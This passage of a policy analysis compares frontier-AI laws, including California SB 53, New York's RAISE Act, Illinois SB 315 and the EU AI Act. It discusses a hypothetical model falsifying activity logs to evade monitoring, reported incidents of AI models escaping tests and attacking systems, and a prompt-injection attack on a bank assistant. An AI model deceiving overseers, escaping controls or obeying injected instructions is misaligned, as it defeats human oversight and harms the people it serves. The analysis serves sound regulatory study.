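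This wording addresses only half of a warning from Bommasani and colleagues, who advise against generic measures of company size, such as the number of employees, because these can include huge firms that are merely trying out AI and miss small ones with influential models, such as China's DeepSeek. Counting only research on general-purpose AI excludes those huge firms but still misses a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

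Regulating the company rather than the model also changes what the law can require. Many proposals require a developer to publish information when it releases a new model, so the law must define "new model". This is difficult because developers constantly retrain their models, combine them and connect them to other software. If every adjustment counted, developers would have to publish constantly, but a definition that counted fewer changes might miss an important one.

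Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report regularly on everything it is training, storing or using. It would disclose whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, what tests it had run and what precautions it had taken. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm.

Suppose a developer reports every January and July. In March it takes an existing model, gives it far more time to reason and connects it to a laboratory's equipment. If the law covered only new models, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, it would have to argue that the change was unlikely to make the system much more capable or more dangerous, which is what a regulator would want to know.

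They treat the "model spec", a document describing how a model should behave, the same way. The company could write one spec or several and group its models however it liked, as long as an up-to-date spec covered everything it offered to the public.

The scheme removes one hard definition but still requires someone to interpret terms such as "major" and "substantial". Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that any law on the subject would raise the same difficulties. That seems right, but the developer would make the first judgement, and it has commercial reasons to decide that a gain was not substantial.

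Whether anyone checks that judgement depends on how strict the law is, which the two authors deliberately leave open. Their options range from disclosure to licences and constant inspections like those in the nuclear industry. In between, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors before its riskiest decisions.

### Splitting up the company

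A developer could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Four subsidiaries that each spend $300 million would all be under the $1 billion threshold, although together they spend $1.2 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this kind of reorganisation. Banking regulation uses tests of common control, which look at whether one company controls another, whatever their formal structure. Labour law can treat closely connected businesses as one employer. Bankruptcy courts sometimes pool the assets and debts of related companies, and other courts can hold owners responsible for a company they use to avoid liability. A sudden reorganisation would also be easy to notice because there are so few frontier firms. Legislators can write the statute to take related companies into account from the start, as California did in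 SB 53 by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

Deals between independent companies are harder to handle. In its discussion of thresholds, a16z cites outsourcing the cost of training as one way a developer might avoid the rules. If the developer pays a contractor to train a model, the bill still counts as the developer's spending. But a cloud company might instead bear the cost in return for a share of later revenue. Tests of common control would not cover this deal, because neither company controls the other. A legislature would need to count the value a developer receives from its partners as well as the money it spends.

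### When dangerous capabilities spread

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that their law would cover too few companies. In a few years, a firm spending $50 million might be able to build a model that is well behind the frontier but can still help someone make a biological weapon. A law with a $1 billion threshold would not cover that firm.

They answer that the largest developers would still need oversight, because the most advanced models would bring their own dangers, such as a greater ability to deceive. This is a reason to keep the law, but the law would still not cover the $50 million firm. They doubt that the number of such firms would stay small for long. If it did, a second company-based law with a lower threshold might cover them.

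Governments could also restrict who may possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would threaten personal liberty and might well fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, and that protection would itself require frontier models. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everything behind the frontier.

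How much this weakens their proposal depends on how fast capabilities spread. Ritchie and colleagues expect that frontier systems will often be the first to develop dangerous abilities. If so, reports from the largest developers would give governments some warning, and two years' warning would be far more useful than two months'. a16z argues that American rules would slow American developers while powerful open models remain available from China and elsewhere. That is a serious objection to a national law that tries to stop a capability from existing, but a weaker one to a duty to disclose the capability, since other countries' models don't make the information less useful.

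### The case for leaving development free

Opponents of developer duties want governments to punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate its development. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that the law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer but does not tell manufacturers how to make hammers. American legislators also put no duties on the basic protocols of the internet, and instead held people and companies responsible for what they did online.

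Perault argues that most harmful uses of AI are already illegal under laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection, so governments should train prosecutors and help agencies share information. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* describes regulating development as "a bank shot", because it tries to prevent fraud by making toolmakers assess how someone might misuse their tools, when the state could prosecute fraudsters directly. a16z has a financial interest in light rules for start-ups, but a February 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum also proposes regulating how AI is used and leaving its development unregulated.

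Other writers make similar but narrower claims. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing it in frontier models, and that developers can't manage the risk alone. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends regulating uses and effects instead of technical specifications. This is a stronger objection to compute thresholds than to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which uses a company's budget as the trigger.

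The approach works best when someone outside the developer commits a recognisable wrong and the state can find and punish them. It offers much less protection against a stolen training method or a model that escapes during a test, because neither involves harmful use by a customer. Punishment also comes too late if a disaster could kill thousands of people. A hammer has almost no hidden faults, so it is a poor comparison if users can't detect the hidden faults in a model.

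Ritchie and colleagues add that many industries have rules at several stages. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and doctors must still prescribe it properly. Aircraft manufacturers, airlines and pilots each have their own duties. Ritchie and colleagues also expect most of the economic benefit of AI to come from its use across the economy, so they think careful rules for a few developers need not slow growth much.

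People who argue for leaving AI development free still accept some oversight of it. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes a national transparency rule that would require developers of the more powerful base models to disclose facts such as who built a model, what period its training data covers and what it is for. It also suggests that a federal office could test models for national security dangers, including the ability to evade human control. In his testimony for the hearing “AI at a Crossroads”, Thierer (2025) asked Congress to override state rules on frontier developers but wanted federal standards bodies to oversee the safety of frontier models, with more authority and money if needed.

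The remaining disagreement is largely about evidence. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, by three a16z staff, argues that policymakers should concentrate on harmful uses until they better understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do. Ball and Ramakrishnan want duties on developers largely to gain that understanding. Their position seems stronger on this point, because much of the relevant evidence is inside the companies, which may be slow to volunteer it. The disclosures a16z proposes would not cover what a developer had learned about its models' dangers or how well it guarded its secrets.

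### Whether the rules would protect big companies

Some costs of complying with a law are about the same for companies of any size. A $2 million assessment would take 10% of a start-up's $20 million budget but only 0.2% of a $1 billion budget. In an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, Perault argues that small companies must therefore divert a larger share of their staff from building and selling products. Appenzeller describes AI start-ups of about seven people, mostly with doctorates in computer science and none with legal training. The fear is that rules written to restrain the largest developers will protect them from competition.

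Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, made a similar argument about liability. The maker of a general-purpose tool can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it, so if the law holds makers responsible for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could offer such tools. Howard would regulate the use of AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, which is closer to the EU's approach than to a16z's.

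Supporters of developer duties reply that a high threshold exempts small firms. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* lists this as one of the advantages of compute thresholds, and a threshold of $1 billion in annual research spending would exempt many more companies. A seven-person start-up would not have to write an assessment, but under the EU's risk tiers it would face the high-risk duties if it sold a hiring tool, with some concessions for its size.

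a16z does not think exemption is enough, because it wants start-ups to compete at the frontier itself. In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller notes that a few doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough to train a model that some people would call frontier. This was a reasonable complaint about SB 1047, which drew its line at $100 million of computing for a single model. It has little force against a threshold ten times higher. Appenzeller and Perault themselves prefer revenue as a test, on the grounds that a company with enough success in the market can probably afford lawyers, although they object to putting a start-up that grows very fast in the same category as Google.

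For a challenger that does cross the threshold, some duties would be much more burdensome than others. If regular reports cost it $5 million a year, that would be half a percent of a $1 billion research budget and would have little effect on whether it could compete. A licensing requirement that delayed each training run by six months could do far more damage, because established companies would have products to sell while they waited and the challenger might have none.

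## What the laws on frontier developers require

The three American state laws on frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois, require the largest developers to publish a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents. None of the three lets officials stop a release because they think the model is too dangerous.

Most of the wording in these laws comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's governor signed a tougher version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but she had negotiated changes with legislators and signed those on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one close to California's. According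 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the main concessions were to define "large" developers by revenue, as California does, instead of computing power, and to cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence and from $30 million to $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definitions and also requires an outside audit.

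| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Frontier developer: trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developer: also had revenue above $500 million the year before, counting affiliates | Same tests, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges | Same tests |
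| **Catastrophic risk** | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident involving certain conduct by a model | Same | Same |
| **Safety framework** | Large developers write, publish and follow one, and review it every year | Same, but it must describe the company's practices "in detail" | Same as California |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Same as New York |
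| **Outside audit** | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| **Whistleblowers** | Bans retaliation against safety staff, who can sue; large developers need an anonymous channel | No provisions | Bans retaliation against safety staff; large developers need an anonymous channel |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
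| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for a company filing; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |

The shared definition of catastrophic risk covers harm above its casualty or damage thresholds only if the harm comes from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. If a criminal gang closely directs a model during a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage, the attack seems to fall outside the definition because people were supervising the model. The laws also exclude harm from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and they don't count a fall in share prices as property damage.

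### One developer under SB 53

Suppose the large developer behind the notes tool trains a new model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold. It then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. SB 53 counts both stages, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes this a frontier model. If the company planned both stages from the start, it became a frontier developer when training began.

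The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If a frontier developer took in $350 million in 2025 and its subsidiary took in $200 million, their combined $550 million makes it a large frontier developer throughout 2026. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million for the first time in 2026 has only the lighter duties until January 2027.

As a large frontier developer, the company must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what protections it then applies, and how it reviews those protections before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the company's use of outside evaluators and recognised standards, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model), incident response,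 and internal governance. The remaining two subjects are the risk of a model getting around the company's oversight while staff are using it, and how the company will keep the framework up to date.

SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for any of this. One company's framework might require extra safeguards once a model can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus, while another's might require them only once the model can guide a complete beginner. Both companies would comply as long as each described its approach and followed it.

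The law makes these promises enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be penalized. According to the law's findings, the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53's list of subjects includes the security of model weights but not the security of training methods, so a framework could comply without discussing the latter. This gap matters for the case for regulating companies because Ball and Ramakrishnan worried about a foreign government stealing a valuable training method.

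A frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** when it releases a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on its use and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A company that already publishes a "system card", a document describing a model and its test results, can include all this in it.

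The company can publish the report on the same day it releases the model, so the state has no time to examine the report before people start using the model. If the company uses a model only in-house, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the model's catastrophic risk, normally every three months.

Suppose that on 1 September the company's engineers discover that a model in use there has been falsifying its activity logs to get past the monitoring software. Under SB 53, this is a critical safety incident if the model deceived the developer to subvert its controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and thereby showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The company must then report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 September. If the engineers found that someone was in imminent danger of death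 or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Under the New York and Illinois rules, the company would have until 4 September to report an ordinary incident. That deadline would be earlier if the company had reasonable grounds to suspect the incident before 1 September.

The other kinds of critical safety incident all require actual harm, so a law meant to give early warning leaves out some of the events that would provide it. If thieves copy a model's weights, the company doesn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless it leads to a death or an injury. If nobody was hurt when OpenAI models escaped a test in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face's systems, that episode would meet the definition only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way just described.

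The public learns little from the incident reports that companies file. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

Only the state attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. In all three states, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but these laws set no civil penalty for those that fail to.

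The attorney general cannot observe a company's internal work, so enforcement depends heavily on employees who report problems. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can themselves sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

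California's SB 53 and the Illinois act both require an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee who uses it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) wrongly presents the Illinois requirement as an advance on California. SB 53's provisions on lawsuits are also more detailed than those in the Illinois act.

### What New York does differently

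New York assigns supervision to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also oversees banks and insurers. The office can make rules to implement the act and can consider requiring companies to report or publish more than the act demands. Although the legislature cut the act's penalties, the office could therefore tighten the disclosure duties without a new statute. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions.

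New York and Illinois also forbid large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only matters such as the company's names, offices, owners and contact details. Unlike a licence, it does not require the state to approve the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

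### The Illinois audit

In California and New York, the developer decides whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds, whether its safeguards are good enough and how to summarise the results. An attorney general can sue over a false summary but would probably learn that it was false only through an employee, a leak or an accident. Illinois requires a yearly review by someone outside the company. This is the only large difference in what the three laws require, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a significant step beyond the other two.

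The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

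The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements and why, and whether its internal controls work, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An auditor could therefore catch a company that promised to test whether each model could help with biological weapons and then skipped the test. But the audit covers only compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and publication, including whether the company kept its own promises. It does not assess whether the thresholds are sensible or the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient.

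Legislators outside Illinois have tried and failed to keep a requirement for outside evaluation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers developments up to June 2026, describes two attempts. California added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage. The first version of the RAISE Act also had one, which met fierce opposition. CSIS also warns that penalties on evaluators could discourage independent researchers from doing this work. That concern is weaker in Illinois, where the penalty for a missed audit falls on the developer.

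### What SB 813 adds

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two more bills on the subject, Senate Bill 813 and its companion, Assembly Bill 1405. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that it does not require anyone to be audited in order to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* wrongly suggests that it does.

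SB 813 instead sets up a way for the state to recognise competent auditors. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must work out how an auditor can become an "independent verification organisation", a body officially recognised for its expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency will consider applicants' technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, and must write procedures for withdrawing recognition. The press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary and the first of its kind in the nation. However, CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut had already enacted similar schemes.

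A voluntary audit could help a developer that is sued over harm from an AI system, because a court can treat an audit under the recognised standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. Developers that expect lawsuits might therefore think an audit is worth paying for.

AB 1405 is stricter, but it regulates auditors rather than developers. It creates a state register of auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would set up a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.

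These laws may be most useful outside California. Illinois will require audits from 2028 but has no state system for approving auditors, so an auditor could cite Californian recognition as evidence of competence. In California, SB 53 still does not require developers to be audited.

### Nine frameworks compared

CSIS compared six state bills, including SB 1047 and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, with three other documents: the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a transparency proposal from Anthropic.

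All nine call for developers to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find. All except Anthropic's proposal also call for security measures, such as protecting model weights. Most protect whistleblowers.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks from the count of nine. CSIS points out that many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups helped shape the different texts. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned and was a vice-chair of a working group on the EU code. The companies had also already adopted many of the measures. The overlap shows which duties governments and developers will accept, and CSIS calls them the minimum that everyone could agree on.

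The frameworks differ much more on which models and harms they cover. The state laws start at 10^26 operations, but the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25, and EU officials can designate smaller models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above the state threshold and about fifteen were between the two thresholds. CSIS concludes that SB 53 in practice reaches only xAI and OpenAI. That count is probably too low, because SB 53's threshold is based on the computing a company actually used, including later reinforcement learning, not on outsiders' estimates.

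Under the EU code, developers should also consider large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which the state laws leave out. A single death can be a serious incident under the EU rules, whereas the American definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. But the EU code often allows more time to report. Developers have ten days to report a death, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for any critical safety incident. CSIS lists Illinois among the states with a 15-day limit, but the enacted law sets 72 hours.

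The comparison also shows how much of SB 1047 disappeared after Newsom's veto:

- **The shutdown duty.** Developers would have needed a "kill switch", the ability to shut down a model and its copies completely. None of the later state bills includes one.
- **Duties on computing companies.** Businesses that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. The later laws leave them alone.
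- **Fine-tuned models.** The bill would also have covered some models that a company had adapted from another, if the adaptation used at least 10^25 operations and cost at least $10 million.
- **Broader harms.** Damage of $500 million was enough, and the bill included other grave harms to public safety. The later laws doubled the damage figure and dropped the general category.

SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. It mentions "due care" only in its introductory findings, as something public safety will partly depend on. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden companies to release models that posed too high a risk, but legislators removed that ban. CSIS thinks California's milder law became a template that made stricter bills harder to sustain. But the 72-hour reporting deadline returned in New York and Illinois, and Illinois kept its audit, so states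 have not followed the template completely.

### Federal orders

Federal policy under President Trump has mostly aimed to limit state regulation of AI. In 2025, Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" rules. The order does not repeal any state law, and the task force still has to win its challenges in court.

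The administration became more concerned about frontier models in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted organisations because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, the White House considered requiring companies to show that such models were safe before release. But the June executive order created only a voluntary scheme, in which companies can give the government access to a model before the public gets it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI separately agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI centre test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done earlier.

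On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Unlike the order, the directive was compulsory, but it did not require Anthropic or anyone else to assess or reduce risks.

CSIS argues that nobody could have forced Anthropic to withhold Mythos in April, and that another company might have released it. The directive complicates this a little, since it shows that the government can quickly limit access to a model when it treats the model as a sensitive export. But the directive is a poor substitute for a safety law, because a model can be dangerous whether its users are foreign or American.

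### Federal bills and the fate of the state laws

None of the federal bills and drafts has become law. Two would override at least some state laws.

The first is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, a step known as preemption, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that, in return, the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. Illinois will require them once a year. Tech Times also reports that House Democrats rejected the proposal within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state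 laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 23 July the same two representatives introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the bill as a version of the state laws with a federal regulator. It would use the 10^26 threshold, which officials could adjust, and require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and report incidents. The very largest developers would have to hire federally licensed independent verifiers, who would assess them continually instead of once a year. An under secretary at the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules.

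The FRONTIER Act's effect on state law is less clear. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, which would leave the states some role, but Congress could give them that role and still override state statutes.

The second proposal that would override state law, a Senate draft, is also the strictest federal proposal. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce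 secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

This would restore the duty of care that California abandoned after SB 1047 and add a power that no state law contains. But as of mid-September the senators had not published any text or settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the bill to face difficulties but still called it the most likely way to get action that year.

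The effect of preemption would therefore depend on what came with it. If Congress passed the Senate draft as the negotiators described it, developers would be freed from several state reporting duties but would face a regulator that could stop a release. If Congress overrode the state laws and replaced them only with voluntary testing, no American law would require a safety framework.

OpenAI has backed the opposite route, in which matching state laws become a national standard in practice. It calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California and New York can already let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, even one that is only guidance. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires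 independent audits at least as strict as its own.

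## The case for binding developers and deployers together

The American frontier laws bind the companies that train models but not those that build products on them, while laws about uses do roughly the reverse. Supporters of combining the two approaches argue that each company in the chain controls risks that the others cannot.

Suppose a software company builds an AI assistant on a general-purpose model and sells it to a bank, which uses it to answer customers' questions about their accounts. A fraudster uploads a document with hidden instructions to reveal another customer's balance. The model's developer could have trained the model to ignore such instructions. The software company could have limited the assistant to the records of the customer who is logged in, and the bank could have shut the assistant down after the first leak. But the bank can't retrain the model, and the developer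 doesn't know which records the assistant can open.

Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, argues in Fast Company Middle East that the right question is what each company needs to contribute to preventing a harm, and how a rule for one company changes what the others do, rather than which one company is best placed to prevent it.

When companies share responsibility, each may assume another has caught a fault. A law that binds several companies therefore has to specify each one's duties and require them to share information. The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt at this so far.

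### Duties on every general-purpose model

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties for developers. They must keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the authorities; give information to companies that build the model into their own systems; adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law; and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

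The duty to inform other companies connects these rules to the Act's risk tiers. The information must give a company building on the model a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable that company to meet its own duties. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, will have to look for bias and state how accurate the tool is, which is harder if it knows nothing about the underlying model.

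The developer may still protect its trade secrets. The Act's minimum list of contents includes the model's intended tasks, its licence and the origin of its training data, but not the results of safety tests. A software company that wanted those results would have to argue that it could not understand the model's limits without them.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites complaints from companies that build on a model and believe its developer has broken the rules. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones. A small company whose only product runs on the developer's model may hesitate to complain.

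Developers of free and open-source models don't have to produce either set of documentation if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover the most capable open models, those with systemic risk. It makes some sense because anyone can examine an open model, but a five-person software company may lack the skill to do so.

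Under the Act, a company that adapts a model can also become a model developer itself. The European Commission's guidelines say this happens when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10^24 operations, the adaptation would have to use more than 10^24, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Even then, the company's duties as a model developer cover only the changes it made. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not legally binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

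### Models with systemic risk

Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can challenge this presumption by arguing that its model is unusual and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument. A developer in California has no such option, because SB 53 defines a frontier model by computing power alone.

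The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, its training data, its test results and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A cheap, widely used model could therefore have the same duties as an expensive one. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

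Unlike the state laws, these rules have no revenue test. A start-up with no revenue that trained a model using 2 × 10^25 operations would have the same basic duties as Google.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces those duties. The developer must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, and report serious incidents without undue delay. It must also adequately protect the model and the hardware that holds it against cyberattack.

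Article 55 of the EU AI Act is stricter than SB 53 because it requires developers to mitigate systemic risks. A developer that faithfully followed a weak safety framework could still break EU law by leaving a systemic risk unaddressed. But Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is meant to answer that question. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to developers of all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies to those whose models have systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but developers must meet the Act's underlying obligations whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while a company that refuses has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic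 and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risk. For each model it must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It may have to add others, such as risks to fundamental rights.

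The developer then defines levels of capability for each danger and decides in advance what risk it would accept at each level. It tests the model, estimates the risk and leaves a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it before going ahead.

Independent evaluators should normally take part. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce.

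Usually by the day of release, the developer sends the Commission a report with the model's test results and the developer's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. The Commission does not have to approve the report before the release, but its officials get a full argument to examine, whereas the public in California gets a summary.

The code also requires reports on some events that California's law leaves out. A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, must be reported within five days even if nobody was hurt, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported within two days.

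Developers under the American laws also set their own thresholds, but in the EU the Commission can disagree with them.

### The Commission's powers

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise a developer that broke these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

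The Commission will usually begin by asking for documents. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself under *Article 92* (Future of Life Institute), after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The detailed procedure, in force since 10 August, also gives a developer facing a fine the right to see the Commission's file and reply to its preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

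If the evidence shows a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which no American state can do. These powers are largely untested. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, in early December 2026, the Commission was assessing replies from the two companies about AI agents that had escaped from tests.

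The EU has not yet tried the full combination of rules, because its duties on general-purpose models are in force but its high-risk duties do not start until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the developer of the model underlying a CV-ranking tool has more duties under the AI Act than the company selling the tool. Older rules, such as medical device law, cover some products but leave many gaps.

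### South Korea's act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also combines rules about uses with rules about powerful AI. Officials called its safety duties for frontier systems a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). South Korea may have been the first country to pass such duties as national law, but the EU's duties had already applied for more than five months when the Act took effect.

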